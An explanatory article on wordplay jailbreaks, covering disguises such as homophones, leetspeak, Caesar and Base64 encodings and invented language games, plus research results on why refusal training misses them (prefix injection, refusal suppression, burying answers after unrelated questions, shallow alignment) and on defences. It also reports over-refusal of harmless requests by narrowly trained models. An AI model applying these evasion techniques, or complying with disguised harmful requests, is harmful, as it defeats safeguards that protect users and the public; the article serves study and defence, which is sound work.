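# Wordplay jailbreaks: why disguised requests get past refusal training, and how far the same tricks carry across language models

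## What is a wordplay jailbreak, and what has to happen for one to succeed?

A wordplay jailbreak is a request for help that an AI chatbot has been trained to refuse, with its meaning hidden behind a pun, a respelling, a letter game, a riddle or a simple code. To succeed, the request has to avoid a refusal and still be clear enough for the chatbot to answer.

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by computing how probable each possible next token is. Developers train it in two rounds. In the first, the model learns grammar, facts and more unusual skills, such as reading Morse code, from an enormous quantity of text. In the second, it trains on a much smaller set of conversations and learns to answer questions. This second round includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

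Its plainest form works by example. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the recipe: mix ordinary questions and their answers with harmful questions and safe refusals, then adjust the model to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the examples:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the example answer | the prompt and the answer so far)

Training raises the probability of every token in the example answer, whether that answer is a bread recipe or a refusal. The formula has no term for harm. The model learns to refuse by imitating examples, as it learns any other kind of answer, and it learns when to refuse from the prompts that developers paired with refusals. The same paper cites a finding by Bianchi and colleagues that refusals making up about 5% of the examples often suffice to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

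Ordinary examples matter as much as refusals in training, because a usable model has to learn the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. In an experiment from *C-ΔΘ* (2026), six models were trained only on refusals, about 700 for each of five categories of harm. They then refused 93–100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones.

Developers can also show the model pairs of answers and train it towards the preferred one, or train it on written reasoning that justifies each decision to help or decline. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared all three methods on three models and found that the choice of method changes how a model computes a refusal.

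A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who tries to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. A wordplay jailbreak modifies the words of P themselves, while many other jailbreaks wrap P in a story or a role to play.

Suppose a developer has trained a baking assistant never to discuss flour, and it declines when a user asks how much flour goes into a loaf of bread. The user then asks how much "flower" to use. If the assistant replies "about 500 grams", the jailbreak has worked. If it recommends a few lavender petals, it has taken "flower" literally and the user still doesn't know how much flour to use. If it declines again, it has presumably recognized that "flower" means "flour".

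In *SoK*, a taxonomy of attacks on language models, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) use "jailbreak" only for attacks on the model's own safety training, and "prompt injection" for text that overrides the instructions of a particular application. The flour question in the example here is a jailbreak because the developer trained the flour rule into the model. If a bakery had only written "do not discuss flour" into the standing instructions of a general-purpose chatbot, the same question would be a prompt injection.

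### The kinds of wordplay

The useful way to sort these disguises is by what they change. The table runs the word "flour" through the main ones.

| What changes | Device | "Flour" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Homophone | flower |
| Sound | Phonetic respelling | flowur |
| Spelling | Reversal | ruolf |
| Spelling | Anagram | fluor |
| Spelling | Moved letters and an added syllable (Pig Latin) | ourflay |
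| Spelling | Leetspeak | f10ur |
| Wording | Code word | "snow", once the user has explained what snow stands for |
| Wording | Riddle | the white powder a miller gets from wheat |
| Wording | Crossword clue | Milled grain (5) |
| Full code | Caesar cipher, three places along | iorxu |
| Full code | Morse | `..-. .-.. --- ..- .-.` |
| Full code | Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters | `ZmxvdXI=` |

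A homophone differs from the other disguises because it is a correctly spelled word with its own meaning. When "flower" stands in for "flour", only the mention of a loaf of bread reveals the substitution. A pun works in a similar way, with one word or sound carrying two senses. Research on this kind of disguise tends to mix it with others. The prompts in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), for example, respell sensitive words as they sound, but they also mix Hindi with English and present the request as a hypothetical. A result from such prompts reflects the combined effect of all three techniques.

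Changes to spelling are visible in the text, as in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. Leetspeak has no official version; for its experiments, *Broken-Token* (2025) uses one in which O becomes 0, E becomes 3, and both I and L become 1. Because I and L share a digit, even this simple scheme loses information, and the reader has to work out from context which letter each 1 stands for.

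Changes of wording can remove the forbidden word from the prompt entirely. The attack in *PUZZLED* (2025) masks key words and gives clues to them in a word search, an anagram or a crossword. The categories can overlap, since an anagram presented as a puzzle changes both spelling and wording. Code words can also fall into two categories. Damianakis and Psounis count rewording as obfuscation, but they classify a declared change of meaning ("in this chat, snow means flour") as manipulation of the instructions, because it adds a rule for reading whatever comes next. This particular declaration also puts the word "flour" back into the prompt undisguised.

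A full code, which replaces every character, is convenient for an attacker because it works on any text. "Shift each letter three places" is a mapping rule, a fixed instruction for turning plain text into disguised text, and it can be applied to "flour", "yeast" or an entire recipe. Reversal also works on any text. Homophones are more limited because many words don't have one. "Flour" can be replaced with "flower", but "yeast" has no homophone. The claim that wordplay is a universal method is therefore much more plausible for codes and letter games than for puns.

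### Where the label comes from

Researchers have not agreed on a name for this family of jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues call it obfuscation and sort it by the size of the unit that changes: characters (leetspeak, Morse code), words (Pig Latin, synonyms, splitting a word into pieces) or whole prompts (translation). *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups misspellings, rewording, look-alike letters from other alphabets, emoji, Base64 and languages with little training data under a single class, "Encoding & Obfuscation". It also lists three more names from other taxonomies, including "Orthographic Techniques".

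The term "wordplay" has been used broadly since at least May 2024, when *AutoBreach* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presented an automatic method for inventing mapping rules. The paper divides jailbreaks written in meaningful language into role-playing and wordplay. Role-playing builds a scenario around a request, and a scenario that suits one request often doesn't suit another. Wordplay manipulates the text directly, and the paper's examples are encryption and encoding. The paper credits wordplay with "universality" because the same rule can work for many requests.

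AutoBreach cites four pieces of work for that claim: a post by Boaz Barak about talking to GPT-4 in Morse code, *Jailbroken*, a paper on translating requests into low-resource languages, and a study of ciphers. None of them is about puns. The closest *Jailbroken* comes to a word game is Pig Latin, which it lists as a possible obfuscation. The rules AutoBreach produced are also letter games and codes, such as reversing a name, splitting it in two, replacing its vowels with numbers or applying a Caesar cipher. Its main result, an average success rate of over 80%, is therefore evidence about letter games and codes, not puns.

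AutoBreach cites the cipher study for universality in its text but marks it as lacking universality in a comparison table. This is probably because Chen and colleagues also require a rule to work on public websites, where users cannot edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The cipher method relies on editing that prompt.

A good part of the apparent power of codes may come from the instructions around them. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of its cipher jailbreak that enciphers nothing. It tells the model to act as an expert in an unspecified code and supplies sample unsafe answers in plain language. On English requests about crime, this version drew unsafe responses from GPT-4 70.9% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the Caesar cipher. With the sample answers but no role-play, the rate was 1.0%.

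Promptfoo's *Wordplay Plugin*, a testing tool for developers, uses wordplay in the everyday sense. It checks whether rhymes, riddles and sound-alikes can get a chatbot to say a swear word. The flour equivalent would be to ask for something that rhymes with "power" and goes into bread. In these tests, the forbidden thing is the word itself, so the model breaks the rule by solving the riddle. A model that fails has produced one rude word, which is far less serious than giving instructions for something dangerous.

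### How researchers count success

Researchers usually measure success by the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the model gave the forbidden help. The judge may be a person, another language model or an automated check for typical refusal phrases, and the choice of judge can greatly change the rate.

The number of tries matters too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the common formula, which counts a request as a success if any one of up to K responses passes the judge. If each independent try has a probability p of succeeding, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A disguise with a 1% chance of working on each try therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in ninety tries. Success rates are hard to interpret without the number of tries, and hard to compare when that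 number differs.

A single rate also combines failures that have different causes. Wei and colleagues partly avoided this by sorting responses into refused, on topic, and unclear, the last covering cases where the model misunderstood the prompt or went off topic. They tested 32 harmful prompts in a range of disguises on models that are now outdated. In leetspeak, GPT-4 refused 84% of the prompts, answered 9%, and gave unclear responses to 6%. In ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, it refused only 22% and answered 16%, while 62% of its responses were unclear. Most attempts with either disguise failed, but the leetspeak ones failed because GPT-4 refused, and the ROT13 ones mostly because it could not follow the request.

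### Three conditions, multiplied

Those two ways of failing suggest splitting success into its parts. For a disguised request to yield forbidden help, the model must decode it, must then not refuse, and must then produce an answer worth having:

P(success) = P(decodes) × P(does not refuse, given that it decodes) × P(useful answer, given both)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds even though the three parts are not independent. A harder disguise tends to lower the first factor, and an attacker who chooses one hopes it raises the second by more.

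Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant in the flour example understands "flower" as flour 90% of the time. When it understands, it answers rather than refuses half the time. When it answers, the quantity it gives is right 60% of the time. The user then gets a usable answer with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27.

| Assistant (all numbers invented) | Decodes | Does not refuse | Useful answer | Success |
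|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Weak decoder | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Strong decoder that checks meaning | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.9 | about 0.045 |

The weak decoder refuses only one in ten of the requests it understands, but it is still fairly safe because it usually misreads the request as being about petals. Real models have also had trouble with decoding. Yuan and colleagues had people check whether 50 responses per cipher were natural and relevant to the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no valid responses in Morse code or the Caesar cipher, while 86% of GPT-4's responses were valid in Morse code and 94% in the Caesar cipher. These figures only approximate the first factor, because the models had to write in the cipher as well as read it, and because the prompts included enciphered samples of unsafe answers. Still, we could infer very little about GPT-3.5 Turbo's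 refusal training from a low jailbreak success rate with Morse code.

The strong decoder understands the disguised request nearly every time, yet it is the safest of the three because it applies the flour rule to what the user means. Skill at decoding is dangerous only when the second factor stays high. That factor is also the hardest to observe. A model that refuses may not have understood the request, since it may decline a garbled string just because the string looks suspicious. One partial check is to send a harmless request in the same disguise. Wei and colleagues did this with a single control prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not handle it in Base64, so its failure to answer the harmful Base64 requests was not evidence of caution.

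The third factor is easy to forget because a model that has not refused looks as if it has complied. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, the attackers translated 50 requests into low-resource languages and sent them to Vicuna, an older open model. Of the final responses, 31 only translated the request back into English. In the flour example, this is like a user asking about "flower" and the assistant replying that the correct spelling is "flour". The assistant has decoded the request and has not refused, but it has not helped the user bake.

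Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a scoring method to deal with this problem. A judge model marks whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The first term corresponds roughly to the second factor above, and the other to the third. No term measures decoding separately, so an assistant that took "flower" literally and one that understood the disguised meaning but gave a useless recipe could both score close to zero. The first, however, might become a real risk as soon as it got better at decoding.

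## Why does refusal training miss a request that it would refuse in plain words?

A disguised request succeeds only if the model decodes it and then complies. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a model complies with a disguised request that it would refuse in plain words. One is mismatched generalization, in which the model has learned to handle kinds of text that its refusal training never covered. The other is competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions and write natural-sounding text conflict with its training to refuse.

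Both are hypotheses that Wei and colleagues could confirm only indirectly, because GPT-4 and Claude are proprietary. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood".

### Mismatched generalization

A model can pick up Base64, leetspeak and reversed spelling in its first round of training without anyone setting out to teach them. Wei and colleagues think it unlikely that the much smaller refusal training includes anything as unnatural as a request in Base64. The baking assistant from the previous section might have seen a thousand refusals of questions about "flour" and none of questions about "ruolf". It can still read "ruolf", but whether it refuses depends on whether what it learned about "flour" carries over to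 the reversed spelling.

The main evidence in *Jailbroken* comes from experiments with Base64. Wei and colleagues encoded the request, the answer or both, and counted how many of their 32 harmful prompts got an on-topic answer.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, plain answer | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 answer only | 6% | 3% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |

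They concluded that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer, but the evidence for this is weak. With 32 prompts, encoding only the request succeeded three times on GPT-4 and never on Claude, while encoding only the answer succeeded twice on GPT-4 and once on Claude. The much larger effect of encoding both is more reliable. It fits slightly awkwardly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, that an unfamiliar request is enough to get past refusal training, because an unfamiliar request achieved very little until the answer was unfamiliar too. Wei and colleagues also count unusual answer formats as a gap in refusal training, so the result fits their broader account.

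Mismatched generalization also requires the model to be able to decode the disguised request. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested this with harmless text on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and concluded that models decode only the ciphers that occur in their pretraining text. All three struggled with the medium and hard ciphers, and with Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare. Rarity may not be the whole explanation, since Bacon's cipher also makes a text almost eight times as long in tokens. If the conclusion is right, the risky codes are those common enough for a model to have learned but which developers left out of refusal training because they are unusual.

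Refusal training can cover one kind of attack and miss others, as it did with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in their test failed. Claude even refused a harmless control request presented as role-play. Yet at least one of the other attacks worked for each of the 32 harmful prompts.

### Competing objectives

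Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these aims conflict by adding an instruction that is harmless in itself but hard to follow while refusing.

Wei and colleagues describe an attack they call prefix injection, in which the prompt asks the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. They suggest that the model follows this instruction because its training penalized it for refusing harmless instructions, and that it then continues with the answer because a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic agreement in ordinary text. GPT-4 gave forbidden help on 22% of the prompts under prefix injection. When the required opening was only "Hello!", the rate was 6%, close to the 3% for plain requests.

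Refusal suppression instead bans phrases common in refusals, such as apologies. It succeeded on 25% of the prompts with GPT-4, while a version with the rules inverted to encourage apologizing never succeeded. Both controls are useful because they keep the general form of the prompt and change only the instruction that is supposed to matter. Claude v1.3 was more resistant. Prefix injection never worked on it, and refusal suppression worked on 16% of prompts.

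Neither technique disguises the request, but both combine easily with a disguise. Adding them to the Base64 attack raised its success rate from 34% to 56% on GPT-4 and from 38% to 66% on Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) likewise reports that framing tricks worked better together than alone in a small test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A combined prompt's success rate is therefore weak evidence of which cause was responsible, and this problem affects most of the wordplay studies below.

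### What preference training optimizes

The imitation loss in the previous section raises the probability of a good answer. Preference training compares two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), gave a widely used version, which makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the training pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

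- x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. For a harmful prompt, y₊ is typically a refusal and y₋ the forbidden help.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. Their ratio records how much more or less likely training has made the answer.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
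- β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to bring the loss down.

In the baking assistant example, let the preferred answer be "I can't discuss flour", the rejected answer "about 500 grams", and β = 0.1. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Once training has made the refusal ten times as likely as it was at the start and the quantity a tenth as likely, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (ln 10 + ln 10), or about 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.49. If the refusal becomes a thousand times as likely and the quantity a thousandth as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

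Every prompt in this formula comes from the training set, so the loss has no term for "ruolf" if the training set doesn't include it. Training on "flour" will still change the model's answers about "ruolf" to some extent, because the same network answers both, but the loss doesn't control how much or in which direction.

One baking assistant might learn to refuse whenever the letters f-l-o-u-r appear, and another whenever a user wants to know about flour. If every training prompt spells the word normally, the two can have the same loss, but only the second would refuse a question about "ruolf", which is "flour" spelled backwards.

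The way the loss changes during training may make the cruder rule harder to replace. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair affects the model in proportion to how wrongly the model currently ranks its two answers. In the example above, that weight starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.2 once both factors reach a thousand. If an assistant already handles its training pairs well by spotting the word "flour", training therefore does little more to push it towards a better rule. This is an inference from the formula. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, not on disguised requests.

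The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the same gap. It trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

average over training prompts of [reward(x, y)] − β × (divergence of π from π₀)

Again, the average covers a chosen set of prompts. The second term keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version, which helps preserve its general skills. Wei and colleagues see such terms as a source of competing objectives, because even safety training has to balance refusal against staying close to what the model learned before.

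### Hiding the word, then burying the answer

In *WordGame*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) designed a jailbreak around two weaknesses they saw in preference training. They argued that models become oversensitive to the harmful words that recur in the training pairs, so removing those words should make a refusal less likely. They also pointed out that the loss compares only two responses, a refusal and a direct answer. Training a model to prefer the refusal may not stop it from giving a different kind of response when a prompt calls for one, such as a solved puzzle followed by the forbidden help.

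The attack replaces the most obviously harmful word in a request with a guessing game, without using a homophone in its place. Most of the clues are about how the word sounds, how it is spelled or when people use it. The model must also write out its reasoning about the clues before dealing with the request. A longer version, WordGame+, adds unrelated general-knowledge questions for the model to answer first.

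Zhang and colleagues added these parts one at a time to separate their effects. They tested on a random 10% of AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Key word hidden in a guessing game | 98% | 62% | 68% | 38% |
| Plus written reasoning about the clues | 100% | 74% | 80% | 46% |
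| Plus unrelated questions | 96% | 86% | 78% | 76% |

Every model refused far less often when the prompt hid one word. The models normally refused the same questions in plain words, and that comparison makes the result much better evidence than a success rate with no baseline. It supports the idea that refusals depend heavily on particular words. However, the guessing game also makes the prompt longer and gives the model a task to complete, and the experiment does not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the missing word.

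The success rate for a single attempt is probably lower than these percentages, because the attack could try again after a refusal. It may have had up to five tries, since the rates closely match the paper's main results, which allowed that many. If so, and if each try had the same independent chance of success, Claude 3's 38% would correspond to about 9% per try and its 76% to about 25%.

The unrelated questions helped most against Claude 3, raising the rate from 46% to 76%, and also helped against Llama 2. The rate fell slightly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to worse answers caused by the extra complexity, but with samples of about fifty requests, such small falls could easily be chance.

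It doesn't seem to matter which questions the attacker adds. Across five random sets, the success rate against Claude 3 never fell below 72%. Extra tasks also made other disguises more effective. Against Claude 3, the success rate rose from 6% to 68% for a method that swaps harmful words for innocent ones, and from 0% to 46% for one based on indirect clues. Disguising the request and burying the answer therefore seem to be partly separate ways to get past a refusal.

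Zhang and colleagues did not test the unrelated questions with an undisguised request, so their results don't show how effective the questions are alone. *Jailbroken* reports a roughly comparable test, in which an attack that placed the harmful request among many random ones succeeded on 44% of prompts with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3. Extra tasks can evidently get many harmful requests past refusal training without any wordplay.

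### Why the first words of an answer matter

The most likely explanation for the effect of extra questions is that refusal training mainly affects how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied this in small open models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

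Starting with a refusal makes even a model without refusal training less likely to give a harmful answer. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence usually continues. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

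To see whether refusal training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its untrained counterpart, token by token, on the text of harmful answers. The two models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. A simple product shows why this can go unnoticed:

P(harmful answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(the rest | request and first token)

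The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training brings the first probability to zero, the product is zero even if the second is still 1. The model then passes an ordinary safety test, but if something gets it past the first token, it will complete the harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful continuations 42.1% of the time when given five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given forty. They suggest that ordinary training rarely corrects this weakness because people who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and because a model that nearly always starts with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning that reinforcement learning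 could penalize.

WordGame+ fills the beginning of the answer with history or science. By the time the model reaches the forbidden request, it has passed the point where it would normally refuse. This would also explain why Base64 worked much better when the answer was encoded as well as the request, since an encoded answer can't begin with a refusal in its usual form.

This explanation calls for some caution because Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, while the opening in WordGame+ is harmless. A harmless opening also doesn't always help an attack, as the "Hello!" control in *Jailbroken* showed. Several paragraphs of obedient answers may have an effect that a single greeting doesn't, either because they move the request further from the start or because they establish a pattern of compliance. The experiments so far don't separate these possibilities.

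The shortcut comes at least partly from what developers put in the training data. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% before this training to 2.8% after it. With forty tokens supplied, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same set of requests, the success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness barely changed. None of these tests involved wordplay.

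It is harder to establish whether the newest models still have this weakness. *ShallowDefend* (2026) states that refusal training in current models is shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 work for the claim. Its method trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect of training across the whole assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models may detect harm later in an answer and still continue. Its method interrupted a harmful answer partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal representations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the answer had gone.

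### Twelve language games

Peng, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, tested the mismatch hypothesis on disguises much closer to wordplay. They took 300 harmful questions from a public collection, 50 from each of six subject areas, and rewrote them using four existing language games and eight they invented. They put the rewritten questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the responses.

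The table shows how each game changes the word "flour" and how often the game succeeded. The last column gives results from the paper's separate training experiment with Llama-3.1-70B.

| Game | "Flour" becomes | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama trained to refuse a different game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubbi Dubbi | flubour | 91% | 61% | 75% | – |
| Leetspeak | f10ur | 93% | 75% | 20% | – |
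| Aigy Paigy | flaigour | 93% | 60% | 83% | – |
| Alfa Balfa | flalfour | 85% | 69% | 63% | – |
| 1. Insert "-a-" between letters | f-a-l-a-o-a-u-a-r | 87% | 61% | 65% | 42–51% |
| 2. Mark odd letters | -1-fl-1-ou-1-r | 47% | 29% | 17% | 26–37% |
| 3. Mark even letters | f-2-lo-2-ur | 46% | 50% | 21% | 28–40% |
| 4. Reverse the middle | fuolr | 73% | 86% | 78% | 23–29% |
| 5. Last letter to the front | rflou | 80% | 82% | 66% | 41–51% |
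| 6. First letter to the end | lourf | 77% | 86% | 81% | 47–53% |
| 7. Shift the vowels | fluar | 83% | 89% | 83% | 65–72% |
| 8. Look-alike symbols | f∥◦ur | 92% | 80% | 10% | 68–75% |

The models failed to help for different reasons. GPT-4o mini refused at most 3% of the questions in any game. Its lower scores came from unclear answers, which made up 70% of its responses to game 2. Claude rarely gave an unclear answer, and most of its failures were refusals.

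Something about the appearance of the text also strongly influenced whether Claude refused, a pattern that Peng and colleagues don't discuss. The four games that put digits or mathematical symbols into words succeeded on 10–21% of questions, while the eight that used only letters, or letters and hyphens, succeeded on 63–83%. Some of the games Claude refused were invented for the study, so training on those exact games doesn't easily explain the difference. Claude may have treated odd-looking characters as a warning sign, or it may have found the original words easier to recognize in those games.

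These results show that a model can follow unfamiliar rules, which seems to conflict with the finding that models can decode only ciphers that appeared in their pretraining text. But the invented games are easy, because most leave much of the original word in place and the prompt states the rule.

Besides stating the rule, the prompt told the model to answer directly, keep to the game's format, never say no and not translate the question into standard English. Telling the model never to say no is a form of refusal suppression, and the disguised answers it was told to give resemble the Base64 answers in *Jailbroken*. The success rates therefore reflect both mismatched generalization and competing objectives. Peng and colleagues report no results for plain questions with the same instructions, so we can't tell from their tables how much the games added.

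Leetspeak succeeded on 93% of questions here with GPT-4o, but on only 9% of prompts in Wei and colleagues' simpler test of GPT-4. The extra instructions used here may explain only part of that gap, because the two studies also used different models, questions and judges. Still, a study of leetspeak alone could easily have found a much lower success rate.

### Training a model to refuse one game

Peng and colleagues then tested whether a model that learns to refuse harmful questions in one game will refuse them in others. They trained eight versions of Llama-3.1-70B, each on one of the invented games. The training data combined disguised harmful questions and refusals with 2.7 times as much general-knowledge material. Attacks succeeded 0–3% of the time when they used the game a version was trained on, and 23–75% of the time when they used one of the other seven.

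They concluded that safety training had failed to generalize from one game to another. The results do not fully support this, because the paper gives no success rates for Llama before the extra training. Game 4, for example, succeeded on 23–29% of questions against the versions trained on other games. If its success rate was 25% before the extra training, learning to refuse another game had no effect on it, but if the rate was 80%, learning to refuse any one of the others gave substantial protection.

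For any given game, the success rate varies by at most 12 percentage points depending on which other game the model had trained on. The differences between games are much larger, with averages ranging from 26% for game 4 to 72% for game 8. These results fit two explanations. Training on one game may have had no effect on the others, in which case the figures are close to Llama's original rates, or training on any game may have made the model more cautious about all of them by a similar amount.

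Training may also transfer between games 2 and 3, the two most similar games. Among the versions trained on other games, the version trained on game 3 has the lowest rate for game 2, at 26%, compared with an average of 33% for the rest. Likewise, the version trained on game 2 has the lowest such rate for game 3, at 28%, compared with an average of 36%. These differences of seven or eight points are small, and games 5 and 6, another similar pair, show no clear effect of the same kind.

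A second test supports Peng and colleagues' conclusion more strongly. They took the model version trained on game 1, which inserts "-a-" between letters, and tested it on four variants that changed only the inserted characters. The variants succeeded on 75%, 90%, 94% and 98% of questions, compared with 2% for the original game. The missing baseline matters much less here, because training can have reduced the success of the 98% variant by at most two percentage points. The 75% variant is weaker evidence, since training could have reduced its success by up to 25 points.

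The variants differ from game 1 in difficulty. Game 1 succeeded on only 42–51% of questions against versions trained on other games, far below any of the variants. The variants insert a consonant between two symbols, as in "@p@", while game 1 inserts a vowel between hyphens, and the variants' format may make the original word easier to pick out. The jump from 2% to 98% is therefore not an exact measure of how much protection a small change removed.

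It is also unclear what the model learned about game 1. Peng and colleagues describe no harmless questions written in that game, in either the training material or the tests. A model that refused everything containing "-a-" would score just as well as one that understood the questions and refused only the harmful ones, and it would fail on the variants in the same way. The result is good evidence that narrow training can produce a narrow rule, but weaker evidence that an understanding of harm fails to carry from one game to another.

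### Broader training

Teaching a model to recognise one disguise at a time is unlikely to work well as a defence, because an attacker can invent another. Research from 2025 and 2026 has studied more general defences, but mostly against other kinds of jailbreak.

The most direct remedy is to train on a wider range of attacks. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer and check it before responding. One version was trained on 63,000 examples from a single collection of jailbreaks, while the full version used 80,000 and added three further attack methods. The full version better resisted two methods missing from its training, TAP and ReNeLLM. Its larger training set is probably not the main reason, because a sample of only 500 examples already produced strong resistance. But TAP was not entirely new to the full version, since it closely resembles PAIR, one of the added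 methods. Both use a second model to improve an attack over repeated attempts. Greater variety therefore seems to help, at least with attacks related to those in the training set.

Another approach, consistency training, trains the model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain version, whereas the preference loss compares two answers to the same prompt. For the baking assistants, consistency training would penalize the one that refuses "flour" but answers "ruolf", a difference that the preference loss on plain prompts cannot detect. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its training set only from cases in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The disguises it mentions are role-play, added text before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests,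 so it is unclear whether the training would carry over to letter games.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a "failure of invariance", in which a change in wording changes the response even though the intent stays the same. It used 100 harmful requests for training and another 100 for testing, with jailbreaks in the same format in both sets. This measures whether the training carries over to new requests, but a test of the mismatch hypothesis would also need new disguises.

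*AttentionSwitch* (2026) suggests that refusal training may not always need examples of disguised requests. Its defence adjusts a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. The defended model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when its harmful training examples were all plain requests, and 96.58% when they also included two families of jailbreaks. It wrongly refused harmless requests at almost the same rate in both cases, 10.32% with plain requests alone and 10.08% with the jailbreaks added. The rejection rates are averages over several kinds of attack, so they could hide a weakness to wordplay. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that refusal training can cover only the forms of request it contains, and it suggests that how developers train a model can matter as much as which disguises they include.

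## What happens inside the model when it works out a disguised word?

A language model works out a disguised word gradually, over a series of processing steps called layers. Researchers can record the model's internal state at each layer. If they have the model itself, they can also change that state and see how the answer changes. Recordings can show that a pattern accompanies refusals, but researchers have to change the pattern to show that it helps cause them.

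### From tokens to meaning

The model first splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Each layer then updates that list in two steps. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the update in a form that simplifies to this:

h = x + attention(this token and all earlier tokens)

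new x = h + MLP(h)

Here x is the token's representation at the start of the layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's representation into probabilities for the next token.

"Flower" is probably a single token, and its representation starts out meaning a plant. "Ruolf" is not a word, so the model would probably receive it in pieces, such as "ru", "ol" and "f", which have nothing to do with baking. The model needs further layers to get from either one to flour, because it has to override the existing meaning of "flower" and build a meaning for "ruolf".

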